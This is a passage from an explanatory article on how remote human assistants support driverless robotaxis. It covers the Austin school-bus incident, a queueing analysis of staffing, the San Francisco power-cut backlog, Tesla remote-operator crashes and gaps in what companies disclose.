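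The companies all hold that the software makes the final decision and can reject bad advice. Koopman objects that software confident enough to reject the advice would not have needed to request it. If the advice can change what the car does, the person who gives it bears some responsibility for safety, however narrow the question was; otherwise, the request is pointless. The companies' argument is stronger when the sensors can check the advice, such as whether a lane is clear, than when the car needs a person to identify something.

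### A wrong answer at a school bus

Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses before any remote worker was implicated. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes from the start of the 2025 school year, and Waymo recalled its software in December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

In the next known case, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars heading the same way as the bus then passed it in the next lane. The Waymo car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus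 while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The automation had correctly stopped the car, and the person reversed that decision. In the formula for the joint failure rate, this belongs in $w$, the harm that people cause when the software is handling the situation. In a test of the software, the stop would have counted as a success. The request was reasonable if the software was uncertain, but it gave a person the chance to overrule a correct decision.

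It is still unknown why the assistant said no. Markey's office raised the possibility of a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence, since Waymo's overseas assistants need only a local one. Neither seems likely to explain an answer about a parked bus from somebody in Michigan. Possibly most such questions concern vehicles that aren't buses with active signals, and assistants get used to answering no, much as people in the dashcam experiment missed more hazards when hazards were rare. Waymo could test this by slipping recorded scenes with known answers into its assistants' queue and counting the mistakes.

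The NTSB has since opened an investigation into another pass, on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### How many assistants does a fleet need?

Remote assistance saves labour because one person can serve many cars. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps about 8.3 workers busy on average (30,000 / 3,600).

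Nine workers would then seem to be enough if requests arrived evenly, but they don't. If requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and answering times vary around 30 seconds, Erlang's formula, a standard one from telephone engineering, gives the share of requests that have to wait.

| Workers on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 34 s |
| 10 | 49% | 9 s |
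| 12 | 18% | 1.4 s |
| 15 | 3% | 0.1 s |

Fifteen workers give excellent service, but they are idle almost half the time, so a manager might be tempted to cut the number.

Now suppose something makes every car ten times as likely to need help. Answering every request would then keep 83 workers busy. Fifteen workers can answer 1,800 requests an hour, and each moving car sends ten, so they can keep only 180 cars moving. The other 820 are stopped, waiting for help. The queue stops growing only because a stopped car doesn't send a second request.

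A surge can cause long waits even if it looks small in the hourly figures. If 300 cars each send one request in the same minute and none sends another that hour, the average load over the hour is 2.5 workers. But fifteen workers need ten minutes to clear the requests, and the average car waits nearly five minutes. The table's figures are based on the assumption that requests are independent, and a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update breaks that assumption for the whole fleet at once. Assuming independence here is the same mistake as multiplying the average miss rates of a car and a driver who tend to miss things in the same scenes.

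These request rates are invented. The only published figure for a whole fleet came from Kyle Vogt, who was running the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. He said its cars spent 2 to 4 percent of their time in remote assistance. At that rate, 1,000 cars would keep 20 to 40 workers busy on an ordinary day, well above the 8.3 in the example.

### San Francisco in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out along major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in these requests that created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power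 Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

The load looks manageable over the whole day. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. If every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, that would have been about 58 hours of work. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. If that many were working that Saturday, they could have answered every request in 50 minutes, provided the requests came at a steady pace and no other city needed the assistants.

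Other things probably lengthened the queue. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. An assistant can't judge a junction without pictures of it. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if they handle each request separately.

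Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It had set up the confirmation checks when its fleet was small, and it is now giving cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation. This is cheaper than keeping hundreds of assistants on standby, and it would have removed the December backlog. But it also removes a human check from every dark junction, so the cars must be able to cross safely without one. The change addresses only power cuts, and the next surge in requests may have another cause.

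### Driving from a distance

Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may also take control of a car at up to 10 mph. By October 2026, the company's crash reports included five collisions with a remote operator in control (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*). Operators hit a fence at 8 mph, a barricade at 9 mph, a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, a dumpster at 1 mph, and a parked SUV at less than 0.5 mph. In at least four of the five, the software had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over.

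Lambert observes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. Any crash database would show the same, because it leaves out the takeovers that went well, so this can't be used to estimate how often remote driving fails. The five crashes do show that remote operators using video can misjudge a gap that a driver in the car would manage at walking pace.

Waymo, by contrast, told Markey that it has never used remote driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). A specially trained team can prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but Waymo says it has used this only in training. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and its competitor Zoox have filed since 2021. The drawback of Waymo's caution is that a car stays where it is until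 someone arrives if its assistants can't advise it out of trouble.

### Passengers and emergency crews

Passengers have no driving duties at Level 4, but if they leave a door ajar, someone has to come and close it. Police and firefighters may have more demanding tasks, such as directing a car by hand signals, moving it, or making it safe after a crash. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles.

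Koopman thinks that responding to an incident can be more critical to safety than any other role, because by then the automation has met something it can't handle. The worst known example is from San Francisco in October 2023. A driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safe, but a taxi driver would have got out to look first.

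### What Waymo's crash record measures

With all these people supporting them, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Through September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. By the company's count, they had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering the first 56.7 million of those miles, Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent).

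Waymo's staff did the analysis, and the human crash rates are estimates that depend on corrections for unreported crashes. But the gap between Waymo's rates and the human ones is far too large for those corrections to explain, and the crash reports are public. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to establish its rate of deaths.

These results are for the joint system, including the remote assistants, the event response team and the decision to pause the service in a power cut. The effectiveness $E$ is strongly positive for the service as a whole, but the figures can't show how much the assistants contribute to it, or whether the assistants prevent more crashes than they cause. The results also come from a particular ratio of vehicles to assistants. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles, or about 44 for each assistant on duty, and a company that doubled its vehicles without doubling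 its assistants could not assume the same results.

Crash rates also omit the failures this section has discussed most, such as the school bus incident and a car blocking a fire engine for five minutes, because neither involves a collision.

### What companies disclose

To evaluate remote assistance, an outsider would need to know how often cars request help, how long they wait, and how often the answers are wrong. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked declined to say how often their staff assist, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility argued that the figures aren't comparable because companies define them differently. That objection is reasonable, since a tap to confirm that a traffic signal is out and a ten-minute rescue would each count as one session, but a common definition would solve the problem.

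Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. The drop shows that its software has improved at passing these obstacles relative to everything else, but the total number of remote interactions could have gone up or down.

Several companies disclosed latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo's averages 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, and May Mobility's worst case is 500. Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk, which they would be for remote driving, where research suggests latency can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds. For a stationary car waiting for advice, a tenth of a second matters far less than the time until a person picks up the request. Markey also asked for that time, but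 the published answers mostly omit it.

Working conditions also vary by company. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's assistants work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

Markey's office found no federal standards for the qualifications, response times or location of remote staff. States can add their own checks, and California's motor vehicle department reviews Nuro's California-based assistants before adding them to the company's permits. The federal crash-reporting order covers driverless cars, but NHTSA has streamlined it to focus on critical safety information, and it does not cover a remote assistant's wrong answer that causes no crash. The wrong answer in Austin became known because the school bus had cameras on its stop arms and the school district complained.
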